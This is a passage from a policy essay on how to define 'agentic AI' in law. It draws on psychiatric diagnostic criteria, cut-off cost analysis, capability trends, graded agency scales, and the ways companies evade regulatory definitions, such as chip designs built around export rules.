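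Tying the logging duty to C would also be more accurate than tying it to the category. The five criteria can combine in 32 ways, 16 of which include C. Of those 16, 11 qualify as agentic AI and five don't. Another five combinations qualify without C. A logging duty on all agentic AI would therefore miss five combinations that can make lasting changes and cover five that can't. If the heating program controlled every floor itself instead of directing other agents, it would meet only A and C, so the duty wouldn't apply even though the program could still burst the pipes.

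### When to keep, split or bypass the category

Variety within a category is harmless when the same response suits every member. Dalgleish and colleagues point out that common antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy help people with many different diagnoses, so a doctor who offers one of these may lose little by using a broad category. Variety is also harmless in an inventory of agentic AI, because officials can list very different systems together, especially if each entry records which criteria the system met.

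Splitting a category makes sense when its members fall into a few groups that need different treatment. For example, National Elf Service describes trials that test anti-inflammatory drugs on depressed patients chosen partly by blood tests for inflammation, which may determine whether the drugs work. A legislature could similarly separate systems that act on request from systems that run unattended, since human approval suits the first group much better.

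However, a split that sounds sensible may do little to reduce the differences within a category. The DSM divides depression into subtypes that are supposed to be more uniform, including melancholic depression, with features such as early waking and weight loss, and atypical depression, with features such as oversleeping and overeating. Buss, Watts and Lorenzo-Luaces (2023), in *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology*, tested this in two American samples. In the larger one, with 5,749 people, a typical pair of depressed people differed on 37.5% of the symptoms, compared with 33% for a typical pair with melancholic depression and 36% for a typical pair with atypical depression. Buss and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from the subtypes. Their test was weak, because it compared typical differences with those of single random pairs, which vary widely,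 but the improvement was small in any case. Regulators should measure how much systems differ within proposed subcategories before a legislature writes them into law.

When a duty exists because of a single feature, it should depend on that feature alone. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* similarly argues that researchers should analyse each symptom separately rather than adding them up, because symptoms are not interchangeable.

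This approach requires a developer to check several tests instead of one. It also makes an assessor's mistakes matter more, as a required core does, so a some-of rule may still be safer for a vague feature such as planning.

Fried (2026) argues that no single classification in mental health will best serve clinicians, researchers and policymakers, and one definition may likewise not suit every duty in a statute. A drafter who still wants one category for several duties can check whether each duty's purpose applies to each qualifying combination. An exemption is enough if the purpose doesn't apply to one or two rare combinations, but the duty needs its own trigger if the purpose doesn't apply to common ones. A drafter can check all 16 combinations on the sample list. For a list as long as the one for PTSD, a drafter could check only the most common combinations, and would need data on real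 systems to know which those are.

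## Setting the cut-off, or using graded scales instead

Even with clear criteria, assessors who agree and data on how much systems differ, a drafter still has to decide how many criteria a system must meet. The sample list requires three of five, but nothing so far justifies that number. One way to choose it is to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

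Suppose there is a probability *p* that a system needs a certain duty. Covering the system is a mistake if it does not need the duty, so the average cost of covering such systems is (1 − p) × C1, where C1 is the cost of a wrong inclusion. Leaving the system out is a mistake if it does need the duty, so the average cost of leaving such systems out is p × C2, where C2 is the cost of a wrong exclusion. Covering them is cheaper when

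(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly excluding a system does nine times as much harm as wrongly including one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The regulator should then cover a system that has a 15% chance of needing the duty, even though it is probably harmless.

To convert this into a number of criteria, the regulator has to know how often systems with each count need the duty. Suppose a follow-up study of the sample list finds that incident reporting is worthwhile for 1% of systems that meet no criteria, 3% of those that meet one, 8% for two, 20% for three, 45% for four and 70% for five. The best cut-off then depends on the costs:

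| Cost of a wrong exclusion, compared with a wrong inclusion | Threshold probability | Criteria to require |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Five |
| 3 times as much | 25% | Four |
| 9 times as much | 10% | Three |
| 19 times as much | 5% | Two |

With these figures, three is the best cut-off whenever a wrong exclusion is between 4 and 11.5 times as bad as a wrong inclusion. A rough estimate of this ratio is therefore often enough to choose a cut-off.

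The estimate may still be biased, because the two kinds of error harm different people. Developers pay for wrong inclusions and can show a legislature their compliance bills. Wrong exclusions mostly harm people who do not yet know they will be harmed, so nobody lobbies on their behalf.

The rule is least helpful for bans. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes C1 ten times C2, so a criminal ban should cover a system only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. But someone who thinks one missed system could kill millions might set C2 a million times higher than C1, which lowers the threshold to about one in a million. Nobody can estimate so small a probability for a particular product. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but better tests can make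 it matter less by showing more clearly which systems are dangerous.

### Lowering the line for gambling disorder

DSM-IV required five of ten criteria for a gambling diagnosis. DSM-5, published in 2013, dropped the criterion about crimes committed to pay for gambling and required four of the remaining nine. Earlier studies had found that most errors under the DSM-IV rule were missed cases, which fell just below the cut-off.

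Stinchfield, McCready and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria*, applied both rules to eight existing sets of data, covering 3,247 people in Canada, the United States and Spain. No laboratory test can confirm a gambling disorder. They therefore assumed that people in treatment for gambling had the disorder and that people recruited from the community did not. Four of the eight samples show how much the effect varied:

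| Sample | Patients missed, old rule | Patients missed, new rule | Community members diagnosed, old rule | Community members diagnosed, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 282 people | 23% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Ontario, 390 people | 17% | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| Minnesota, 1,062 people | 5% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Minnesota, 212 people | 1% | 0% | 10% | 17% |

The new rule reduced misses in all eight samples, but wrong diagnoses rose in five and stayed the same in three. In the Spanish sample, it found 24 more patients with no additional wrong diagnoses. In the smaller Minnesota sample, it found one more patient and wrongly diagnosed nine more people from the community, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a wrong diagnosis.

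Stinchfield and colleagues consider misses the more serious error, because a person wrongly told they have no disorder may keep gambling. They add that fewer misses could justify the change even if overall accuracy fell. They do not say how large a fall they would accept, and a drafter needs that number. Some of the nine people may have had an undiagnosed disorder, in which case the new rule did better than it appeared to.

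The samples also contained a far higher proportion of patients than an ordinary population does. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a gambling disorder. With the error rates from the larger Minnesota sample, the new rule would correctly diagnose about two more of them and wrongly diagnose about 30 more people who don't have the disorder. A missed case would have to be about 15 times as harmful as a wrong diagnosis to justify the change. A cut-off that works well in a clinic can therefore be too low for screening the public. Likewise, a cut-off for agentic AI that a regulator has tested on suspicious products may be too low for the whole market.

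Dropping the criterion about crime changed the diagnosis of only five people out of 3,247, because nearly everyone who met it also met at least four others. This was so even though the criterion seems a good sign of the disorder, since between 19% and 67% of patients met it, depending on the sample, and hardly anyone in the community did. It was also hard to assess, because some people did not think of writing a bad cheque as a crime and others were afraid to admit to a crime. A drafter can use the same test to shorten a list, by removing one criterion at a time and counting how many AI systems change category.

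Stinchfield and colleagues could compare the two rules only because the earlier researchers had recorded each criterion separately. If a regulator records only "agentic" or "not agentic" for each product, it will have to reassess every product before it can tell which ones a new cut-off would reclassify.

### Narrowing the autism diagnosis

DSM-5 made autism harder to diagnose. DSM-IV required at least six of twelve signs for autistic disorder, with a minimum from each of three groups, which allows 2,027 combinations. It also had looser diagnoses for people who fell short. DSM-5 replaced these with a single diagnosis that requires all three of its signs of social difficulty and at least two of four kinds of repetitive or restricted behaviour. In effect, it replaced a some-of rule for social difficulties with an all-of rule, and the new criteria allow only 11 combinations. Yet Kent, Carrington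 and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnosing Autism Spectrum Disorder*, observed in the year DSM-5 came out that no study had considered how changes within each part of the list would affect its accuracy.

Estimates of how much the new criteria reduced autism diagnoses vary widely. *Heterogeneity thwarts autism explanatory power* (Waterhouse, 2022) cites a review by Kulage and colleagues in which more than half of the studies found reductions of 25% to 68%. The check that helped the merger go through had found that 91% of children kept a diagnosis. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* found that, in American surveillance data for 2014, the new criteria lowered the count by only about 3% for boys and 6% for girls.

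The results varied partly because, as *The Diagnosis of Autism* explains, the first alarming ones came from early drafts of the criteria, which differed from the published version. The results also depended on the evidence about each person. According to Volkmar and Reichow (2013), in *Autism in DSM-5*, many people kept their diagnosis when researchers used full diagnostic instruments, but the criteria worked less well with only one source of information or outside research settings. Similarly, a legislature that tests a new definition of agentic AI on product brochures could conclude that the definition excludes far more products than it does.

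People with the greatest cognitive ability and the least typical symptoms were most at risk of losing a diagnosis. Kulage and colleagues warned that many people now fell outside the thresholds for state, school and insurance services. The inference was reasonable, but studies that apply new criteria to old records cannot show how many people lost a service.

A note in DSM-5 says that anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder or the broadest related category should receive the new diagnosis. The new criteria were therefore a barrier mainly for people who had not yet been diagnosed. The surveillance data fit this pattern. Children whose records showed they qualified for autism special education were 2% more likely to meet the new criteria than the old ones, while children with no earlier diagnosis or eligibility were 47% less likely.

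The total number of diagnoses still kept rising. One possible reason, according to *Machine Learning Differentiation of Autism Spectrum Sub-Classifications*, is that DSM-5 allowed doctors to diagnose autism in people who also had ADHD, which the earlier edition had ruled out. A rising total can therefore hide a particular group's loss of access.

An exemption for existing cases would be riskier in AI law. Autistic people and their families usually want to keep the diagnosis because it brings help, whereas developers usually want to avoid being labelled if that means taking on legal duties. If a legislature lowered the cut-off for licensing but exempted products already on sale, those products could escape review permanently, and new competitors would bear costs that established companies did not. Giving existing products a fixed period to comply would be fairer. If the legislature raised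 the cut-off instead, it would need to protect customers who rely on incident reports and may not know that the reports have stopped.

### Why fixed numbers age

Gambling and autism change slowly enough for researchers to study a cut-off for years, but AI changes too fast for that. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 10 in one year and 100 in two.

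The best public models now reach about 27 hours. If a legislature set a cut-off at 100 hours to cover only models beyond today's best, public models would reach it in about seven months. SB 1106 spent six months in the California legislature and did not become law.

Whether this makes the cut-off obsolete depends on its purpose. If a legislature wants to single out the most advanced models, it must keep raising the number. If it chose 100 hours because a model with that ability can do serious damage unattended, the number is still right when every model passes it, and the law should then cover every model. Companies will probably still call such a threshold outdated, so the legislature should state its purpose in the statute.

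Time horizons would also be difficult to use as a legal test, because a single model's horizon is too uncertain to decide whether a company needs a licence. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the data can still be used to follow the trend. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 27 hours could really be at 12 or 62.

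Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A statute that multiplied its cut-off by the same factor every year could raise the required difficulty a lot in one year and very little in another.

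The test may also become too easy for newer models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a model that METR put at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. METR has since added harder ones, so a statute that relied on its figures would have to specify a version of the test or let an agency choose one. The tasks are also mostly about software, so the results may not apply to an agent that books travel. Epoch AI, a research group that found a similar acceleration on several measures, warns that progress may be slower on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

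Thresholds based on training computation can become both too broad and too narrow. As of early December 2026, the EU's Act and the Sanders and Casar bill both set the threshold at 10^25 operations. As training budgets grow, ordinary models will pass it. But better methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so capable models can fall below it. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^24 three years later. A developer can also make an agent more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work, without changing the computation used in training.

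The European Commission can correct for this by using Annex XIII to designate models below the cut-off, or by changing the cut-off, but only if officials notice the problem in time.

### Whether a list suits systems that do not exist yet

Criteria can become outdated even if they contain no numbers. Someone drafting criteria in 2026 will choose features that separate that year's agents from its chatbots, and the agents of 2028 may not have those features.

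Biologists have a similar difficulty defining life, since they know only life on Earth but want to recognise life on Mars or in a synthetic cell. In *The problem of defining life* (2026), Abbott and Persson collected about 30 criteria from textbooks and research papers and applied them to 32 things, from humans and yeast to snowflakes, viruses and memes. They analysed the results twice, counting seven doubtful cases, such as viruses and sperm, once as living and once as non-living.

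When the doubtful cases counted as non-living, either feeding or keeping a stable internal state was enough to sort all 32 correctly. When they counted as living, a statistical model using the full set of criteria was right only 44% of the time. Only three criteria (movement, enzymes and self-sustaining chemical cycles) ranked among the top five predictors both times. So the choice of criteria depended heavily on a decision about borderline cases that no one could make from the data.

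Abbott and Persson also found that broad criteria, such as order and adaptation to the environment, were among the worst at separating known living things from the rest, even though these criteria should be the most useful for recognising unfamiliar organisms. They conclude that a strict definition covering all present life on Earth is unlikely to help with new forms.

The conclusion is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. With only 32 cases and so many criteria, a statistical model can easily go wrong. In one analysis, the model was right 44% of the time, while calling everything "living" would have been right 75% of the time. The study also included no truly new form of life, so it could not show that the narrow criteria would fail on one.

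New kinds of AI system appear every few months, so regulators can test their criteria on systems that didn't exist when the criteria were chosen, which biologists cannot do. A drafter could choose the criteria using products released before January 2026 and then apply them to products released afterwards. If the list misses many of the newer agents, its criteria are probably tied to one generation of technology. "Operates a web browser" might fail this test, while "makes a change that lasts after its session ends" is more likely to pass. Assessors would have to decide which of the newer products should be subject to the duty before applying the list, so that they couldn't adjust their answers to fit it.

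### How psychiatry grades instead of sorting

Some psychiatrists and psychologists would rather use a graded scale than a single cut-off. Someone with four symptoms of depression and someone with five may be almost equally ill, but only the second can receive the diagnosis. A graded scale would give them similar scores.

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, is the most ambitious system of this kind. Its developers group symptoms that tend to occur together in large groups of people, then arrange these groupings in layers. For example, a broad "internalizing" spectrum contains narrower groupings for distress and for fear. A patient is given a position on each scale and doesn't have to be classed as having or not having a disorder. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab writes that HiTOP's broad spectra are more stable than DSM categories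 and more closely linked to outside evidence.

Aftab also explains that people use the word "dimension" in three senses. In the weakest sense, a dimension is any count or average, such as the number of symptoms someone has. A stricter sense requires the items to rise and fall together, so that one underlying trait can explain them. The strictest also requires evidence that this trait is distinct from related ones. Replacing "agentic" with a score from 0 to 5 on the sample list would give a dimension only in the weakest sense. The score would look more precise than the label, but two products could both score 3 and still be very different.

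In ICD-11, the World Health Organization combined a cut-off with a graded scale for personality disorder. It replaced most of the separate types with one diagnosis, which clinicians rate as mild, moderate or severe. They can then describe the patient's traits, such as detachment or disinhibition. A milder category, "personality difficulty", falls below the cut-off for a disorder.

The next DSM may do something similar. In January 2026, as American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced, a committee published five papers proposing that an assessment should have four parts:

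1. the patient's circumstances, including income, culture, daily functioning and quality of life
2. biological measures, such as blood tests or brain scans
3. diagnoses, which can be broad or specific and can include a severity rating
4. symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

The committee accepts that many symptoms vary by degree, but it keeps the diagnoses because "clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options". It also wants to revise the manual continuously online instead of waiting for a new edition. DSM-5 had already offered graded measures of symptoms, but in a section that many readers treated as optional.

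In Psychiatric Times, Aftab objects that the plan leaves out psychological traits and that the manual still does not explain its thresholds. Doctors choose the threshold for high blood pressure to reduce heart disease, but the DSM's thresholds do not clearly optimise any outcome. Spitzer said of the five symptoms required for depression that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". The committee that set a twelve-month minimum for prolonged grief disorder reportedly chose a longer period than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash. Aftab accepts educated guesses but wants the manual to state which thresholds are guesses.

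Amador Rivera, in *Notes from a South American Psychiatrist on the Future DSM*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that the DSM's main fault is that it groups together patients who need different treatments, and that describing them in more detail will not separate them. For example, a cheap blood test for inflammation may show which depressed patients will respond to certain drugs. Under the roadmap, doctors would note the result beside the diagnosis, but Rivera thinks the test should change the diagnosis itself if it proves valid. This matters most where specialists are scarce, as in Bolivia, where he works, because doctors there have little time for information that does not affect treatment.

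The same objection applies to an AI law that requires developers to publish scores for autonomy, memory and tool use but imposes identical duties for every agentic system. The scores would create paperwork without making the law more accurate.

### Scales for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four scales, each running from 0 to 5:

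- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment.
- Goal complexity rises from a single direct goal to goals that the system breaks down, balances and eventually generates for itself.
- Generality is the range of tasks that the system can do.

They use the scales to draw "agentic profiles" of four systems: AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go; Waymo, a driverless car; and two language models, one of which can use tools.

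| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles contain information that a single label would lose. AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude with tools, but it can only make moves in a game. A total score would lose information too. Claude's total is 13 and Waymo's is 14, but Claude mainly needs limits on accounts and tools, while Waymo needs crash tests.

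Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach different safeguards to different scales. An agent with little autonomy might need only a periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Agents with higher efficacy need stronger safety measures, and those with complex goals need more sophisticated ways of checking what they are doing. An agent's generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

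The scales are not yet precise enough for a statute. The efficacy scale combines the size of an agent's effects with its type of environment, which can be simulated, mediated (where the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent that deletes a live database fits none of these, because the database is real but not a physical object, and the agent deletes it without going through a person. A legal version would need a fourth environment for direct digital action. The scale also gives the same score, 3, to complete control of a simulation and to a minor effect on the physical world.

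Some of the ratings are also debatable. The paper gives ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, a level that requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, but also says that it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. Another assessor could reasonably give it a 2. The paper does not test whether assessors agree, and says that consistent measurement still needs work.

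Their autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At level 2, a car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under specified conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. These levels are useful to regulators because each specifies what the human has to do.

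Driving-automation levels are harder to apply to general-purpose agents. Driving is one activity, so people can say roughly how much of it a car does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 requires an agent to perform "the majority of tasks" independently, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed set of tasks to count. That is partly why their scale and the OECD's rate the ticket agent so differently. For most legal duties, the OECD's approach of measuring human involvement in each action seems better, because an assessor can check whether a person approved a purchase without first listing everything the agent might do.

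### Combining scales with yes-or-no duties

The main argument against graded scales in law is that a duty either applies or does not. A court has to either convict a developer or acquit it, and a company has to know before a launch whether it needs a licence. The DSM committee makes the same point about decisions on treatment.

This is a good reason to have cut-offs, but a weak reason to have only one. Doctors measure blood pressure on a continuous scale and can use one threshold for giving advice and a higher one for prescribing a drug. A statute could likewise define scales once and let each duty set its own line. For example, it might require an inventory entry at efficacy 2, incident reporting at efficacy 3, and a licence when autonomy and efficacy are both at least 4. Applied to the four profiles, these illustrative lines give:

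| System | Inventory | Incident reporting | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every answer is a clear yes or no, although the statute doesn't require anyone to decide whether a system is "agentic". The drafter can apply the cost rule to each column separately, which will usually set the cut-off well lower for an inventory than for a licence.

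Some duties can also vary with a product's score. An auditor might inspect a product at efficacy 3 once a year and a product at efficacy 5 every month. This makes small scoring errors matter less and gives developers less reason to keep their products just below a cut-off.

However, a scale does not remove disagreement at the cut-off. If two assessors differ over whether a product's autonomy is 3 or 4, they also differ over whether it needs a licence. Four scales with six levels each give assessors more chances to disagree than five yes-or-no criteria, and small developers would have to pay for more tests. A legislature should therefore include a scale only if at least one duty depends on it, and should test whether assessors agree at the levels where duties begin. In the example above, no duty uses goal complexity or generality, so the statute could leave both out.

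A simpler hybrid would keep the sample list but grade criterion C. An assessor could record the largest payment a product can make without approval, such as €10, €1,000 or €50,000. A payments law could then set its cut-off in euros, which a developer can easily check.

### Scheduling reviews

A cut-off needs a review date, and the right interval depends on how fast the thing it measures is changing. A regulator willing to let time horizons quadruple between reviews would need to review a cut-off based on them every 7.2 months at the current rate. A limit on unapproved payments could probably go several years without review, because a better model does not change the harm done by losing €1,000.

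Few legislatures can amend a statute every seven months, but a legislature can put the purpose and the scales in the statute and let an agency adjust the numbers within stated limits. Since *Loper Bright*, the US Congress would have to grant that power explicitly. For a ban with prison terms, the legislature should probably set the number itself and accept slower changes, because an agency could otherwise create new crimes by changing the number.

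Reviews on fixed dates may be too slow on their own. The statute could also require a review when the share of products above the cut-off doubles, when products below it cause a set number of serious incidents, or when an outside body replaces the test that the cut-off uses. If nobody renews the cut-off by its review date, it could stay in force for a short period while the agency explains the delay to the legislature. If it lapsed immediately, opponents could remove it by obstructing the review.

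Frequent changes also have drawbacks. Stinchfield and colleagues warn that researchers cannot directly compare gambling studies that used DSM-IV with those that used DSM-5, and Volkmar and Reichow think that abrupt changes in autism diagnosis cause problems for research and services. A regulator could reduce these problems by applying both the old and new cut-offs for a year and publishing how many systems meet each. It should also announce changes on fixed dates, so that developers do not have to redesign a product halfway through a launch.

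Individual products need reassessment too, even when the cut-off stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools, memory or a wider release can change an agent's profile even if the model stays the same, and they favour regular reappraisal of each deployment. With only a yearly check, a chatbot that gained access to bank accounts could go months without reassessment. The statute could instead require a new assessment whenever a developer adds a tool that can make lasting changes, removes an approval step or replaces the model. Routine bug fixes would not require one.

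## Preventing evasion and strategic use of the criteria

If adding a payment tool triggers a new assessment, a developer may leave the tool out or let another company supply it. Any definition with consequences gives people a reason to avoid meeting it if it brings a burden, or to try to meet it if it brings a benefit, as when a claimant exaggerates symptoms to win compensation. Sometimes the assessor changes the label even though the facts stay the same.

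### When a diagnosis is worth money

PTSD is easy to fake because, as *Malingering and PTSD* explains, the diagnosis relies heavily on patients' own accounts of their symptoms. The paper cites an estimate that at least 20% of combat veterans seeking compensation fake or exaggerate the disorder. Nobody can know the true figure, since a successful faker is recorded as a genuine case. Faking does not seem to take much skill, since Burges and McMillan (2001) found that people with no training could reproduce PTSD on a symptom checklist. A checklist makes faking easier by showing claimants what the assessor is looking for, and a some-of rule also lets them choose whichever symptoms are easiest to describe.

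Organisations respond to such incentives too. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, pays private plans more for members with more serious diagnoses. In the traditional public programme, diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, examined how the average risk score of a whole local population changed as more of its members joined private plans. They did not compare the two groups of patients directly because healthier people might prefer one kind of insurance. Moving people between insurers should not make a population sicker, so a rise in the average suggests a change in how doctors and insurers record illness. They estimated that private plans gave people risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in the traditional programme, costing the public billions of dollars. According to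 the University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), the excess was highest in the plans most closely integrated with doctors, such as those that doctors owned.

This is strong evidence that payment affects diagnosis, but not that 6% to 16% of the diagnoses were false. A private plan may find real illnesses that a doctor in the traditional programme had no reason to record.

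The same uncertainty applies to schools. In the 1990s, Texas gave school districts extra money for each student with a disability, in amounts that varied between districts and over time. *The impact of fiscal incentives on student disability rates* (Cullen, 2003) used the variation caused by state policy to estimate how districts responded. According to the University of Michigan's *Many schools designate students as disabled to garner aid*, the study covered more than 1,000 districts over six years and found that a 10% increase in the extra revenue raised the disability rate by 1.4%.

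The averages allow a rough check of the headline result. The extra revenue grew by about 9% a year, which at that rate of response would raise disability rates by about 1.3% a year. Disability rates actually rose by 3.6% a year, so the money would explain about 35% of the rise. The university's summary gives the share as "more than 35 percent", and the published paper gives it as nearly 40%. Some of the additional students may have had disabilities that schools had previously ignored because they could not afford to help.

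Texas later pushed schools in the opposite direction with an unofficial and illegal cap on the share of students in special education. *Texas special education cap's associations with disability identification disparities* compared fourth-grade students in Texas and neighbouring states from 2003 to 2017, in two samples of about 150,000 each. After the cap, Black students and students still learning English in Texas became gradually less likely to be identified as disabled than similar students in neighbouring states. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas' illegal special education cap* (2019) describes a study by Ballis and Heath in which students who lost their special education status had much lower odds of graduating. Their test scores and attendance did not fall, so the drop in graduation may have been mainly because they now had to meet a higher standard, rather than because they learned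 less without the services.

Together, the Texas studies suggest that schools labelled more students when labels brought in money and fewer when the state discouraged labelling. An AI regulator should therefore never give its assessors a target, high or low, for how many products to classify as agentic.

### When the assessor changes the label

Doctors sometimes avoid recording a diagnosis they believe is correct. Rost and colleagues (1994), in *The deliberate misdiagnosis of major depression in primary care*, surveyed 444 American primary care physicians, 70% of those eligible. Half (50.3%) said that within a two-week period they had recorded a different code for at least one patient they recognised as meeting the DSM criteria for major depression. Overall, 31% of the depressed patients received a substitute code.

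The most common reasons doctors gave were problems with insurance payments and doubt about the diagnosis. Doubt is an odd reason, because the question was about patients whom the doctor recognised as depressed, so some of this "deliberate misdiagnosis" may have been ordinary caution. The figures also rely on doctors' own reports, and some doctors may not have wanted to admit to miscoding.

Many of these doctors were probably trying to protect their patients from an unfair rule. Similarly, if a ban with prison terms seemed to cover a harmless poker program, a sympathetic AI auditor might decide that bluffing does not count as deception. That might be the right outcome for the program's owner, but it would make the official record wrong and mislead anyone using it to study which systems cause harm. When assessors keep bending a criterion in the same direction, the legislature should check whether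 the duty is too heavy.

### How many criteria a developer has to remove

Suppose a product meets *m* criteria and the definition requires *k*. To escape, the developer has to get the count down to *k* − 1, so the number of criteria to remove is:

m − (k − 1) = m − k + 1

Under an all-of rule, a covered product meets every criterion, so *m* and *k* are equal and the developer has to remove only one. Under an any-of rule, *k* is 1 and the developer has to remove all *m*. A some-of rule falls in between. An agent that meets all five criteria on the sample list has to lose three, but one that meets exactly three has to lose only one.

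A required core makes escape easier, because the developer can simply remove the core.

| Rule | Removals for a product that meets A, B and C | Removals for a product that meets all five |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 3 | 5 |
| Any three of five | 1 | 3 |
| Any three of five, including A or C | 1 | 2 |
| A plus any two others | 1 | 1 |
| All five | Already outside | 1 |

A vendor that wants its system to qualify must meet *k* − *m* more criteria. The chatbot with web search and memory needs one more, which its developer could meet by having it start a second chatbot.

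Whether a developer removes features to evade a rule depends more on the sales it would lose than on the number of features. Suppose that a developer would lose €50,000 in sales by removing memory (D), €100,000 by no longer directing other agents (E), €400,000 by removing tools (B), €500,000 by making the product wait for instructions (A) and €700,000 by stopping it from changing anything outside its session (C). If the product meets all five criteria, the developer can avoid an all-of rule by removing memory alone, which costs €50,000. Avoiding the three-of-five rule requires at least three changes, and the cheapest three (D, E and B) cost €550,000. Avoiding an any-of rule requires all five, which cost €1.75 million. A developer facing a licence that costs €300,000 would therefore redesign the product only under the all-of rule.

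But a product that meets only A, C and D can escape the three-of-five rule by dropping memory, at a cost of €50,000. It would still pursue goals and make lasting changes unattended. Developers can evade the rule this way whenever a product needs a criterion to reach the cut-off and the feature that meets it is cheap to remove. Drafters should therefore estimate the cost of removing the feature behind each criterion, starting with products that barely qualify.

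Changing a product so that it no longer meets a criterion is evasion only if the change does not reduce the harm that the legal duty is meant to prevent. If a developer removes a product's ability to make payments, for example, a law about unauthorised payments has worked.

### A chip designed around an export rule

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips used for AI. Under the main rule for individual chips, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, exchanging data at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 met only one of the two criteria, so it did not need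 a licence under this rule.

This was legal, and it had a real effect, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once and slower connections make that less efficient. But the A800 was close enough to the A100 to be a useful substitute, and the US government evidently agreed. In October 2023 it dropped the limit on data exchange, so that a chip with enough processing performance needed a licence however slow its connections were. It also added a limit based on performance relative to the chip's area, partly to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips.

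Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. This time it had to give up far more, since the H20 had only about a seventh of the processing performance of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the limits changed. But the revised rule did not limit abilities it didn't measure, so the H20 kept its fast memory, which made it good at running finished models.

The government took a year to close a gap that Nvidia had found in about a month. It could act even that quickly because an agency had written the limits and could change them without a new statute.

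### Employers who judged their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, and must publish the results and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

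The definition depends partly on the technology and partly on how much influence the employer gives it. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An any-of rule like this should be hard to escape, but a typical employer might meet only one of the three conditions, and could then leave the category by stating that recruiters give the software's score no more weight than the interview. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties because they describe their hiring differently.

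*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how this worked. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but this does not show that those employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or posted an audit where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. When they asked the employers directly, only 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The sample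 came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers.

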